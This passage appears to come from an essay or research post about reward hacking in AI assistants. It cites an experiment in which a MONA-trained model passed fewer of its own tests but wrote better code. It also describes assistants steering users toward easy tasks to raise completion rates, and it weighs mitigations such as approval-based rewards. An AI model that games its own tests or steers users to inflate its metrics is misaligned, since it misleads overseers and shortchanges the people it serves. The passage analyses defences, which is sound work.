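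But a lower measured score doesn't always mean less useful work. In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better programs. Likewise, an assistant that stops steering people towards easy tasks will have a lower completion rate, even if it helps them more.

Users may also want fewer suggestions than would make them most productive, as the programmers studied by Chen and colleagues did. A cap on interruptions would reduce productivity somewhat, but people would prefer working with the assistant.

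The drawbacks also differ between measures. Labelling notes and leaving accepted suggestions out of a user's profile remove little that anyone would miss, so both seem worth doing before anyone has proved steering is common. Replacing completion rewards with approval could have much bigger drawbacks, and makes most sense where an assistant chooses its own proposals, keeps notes for months and learns from what happens later. Users who want an assistant to make more decisions can still ask for that and set the budget and end date themselves.
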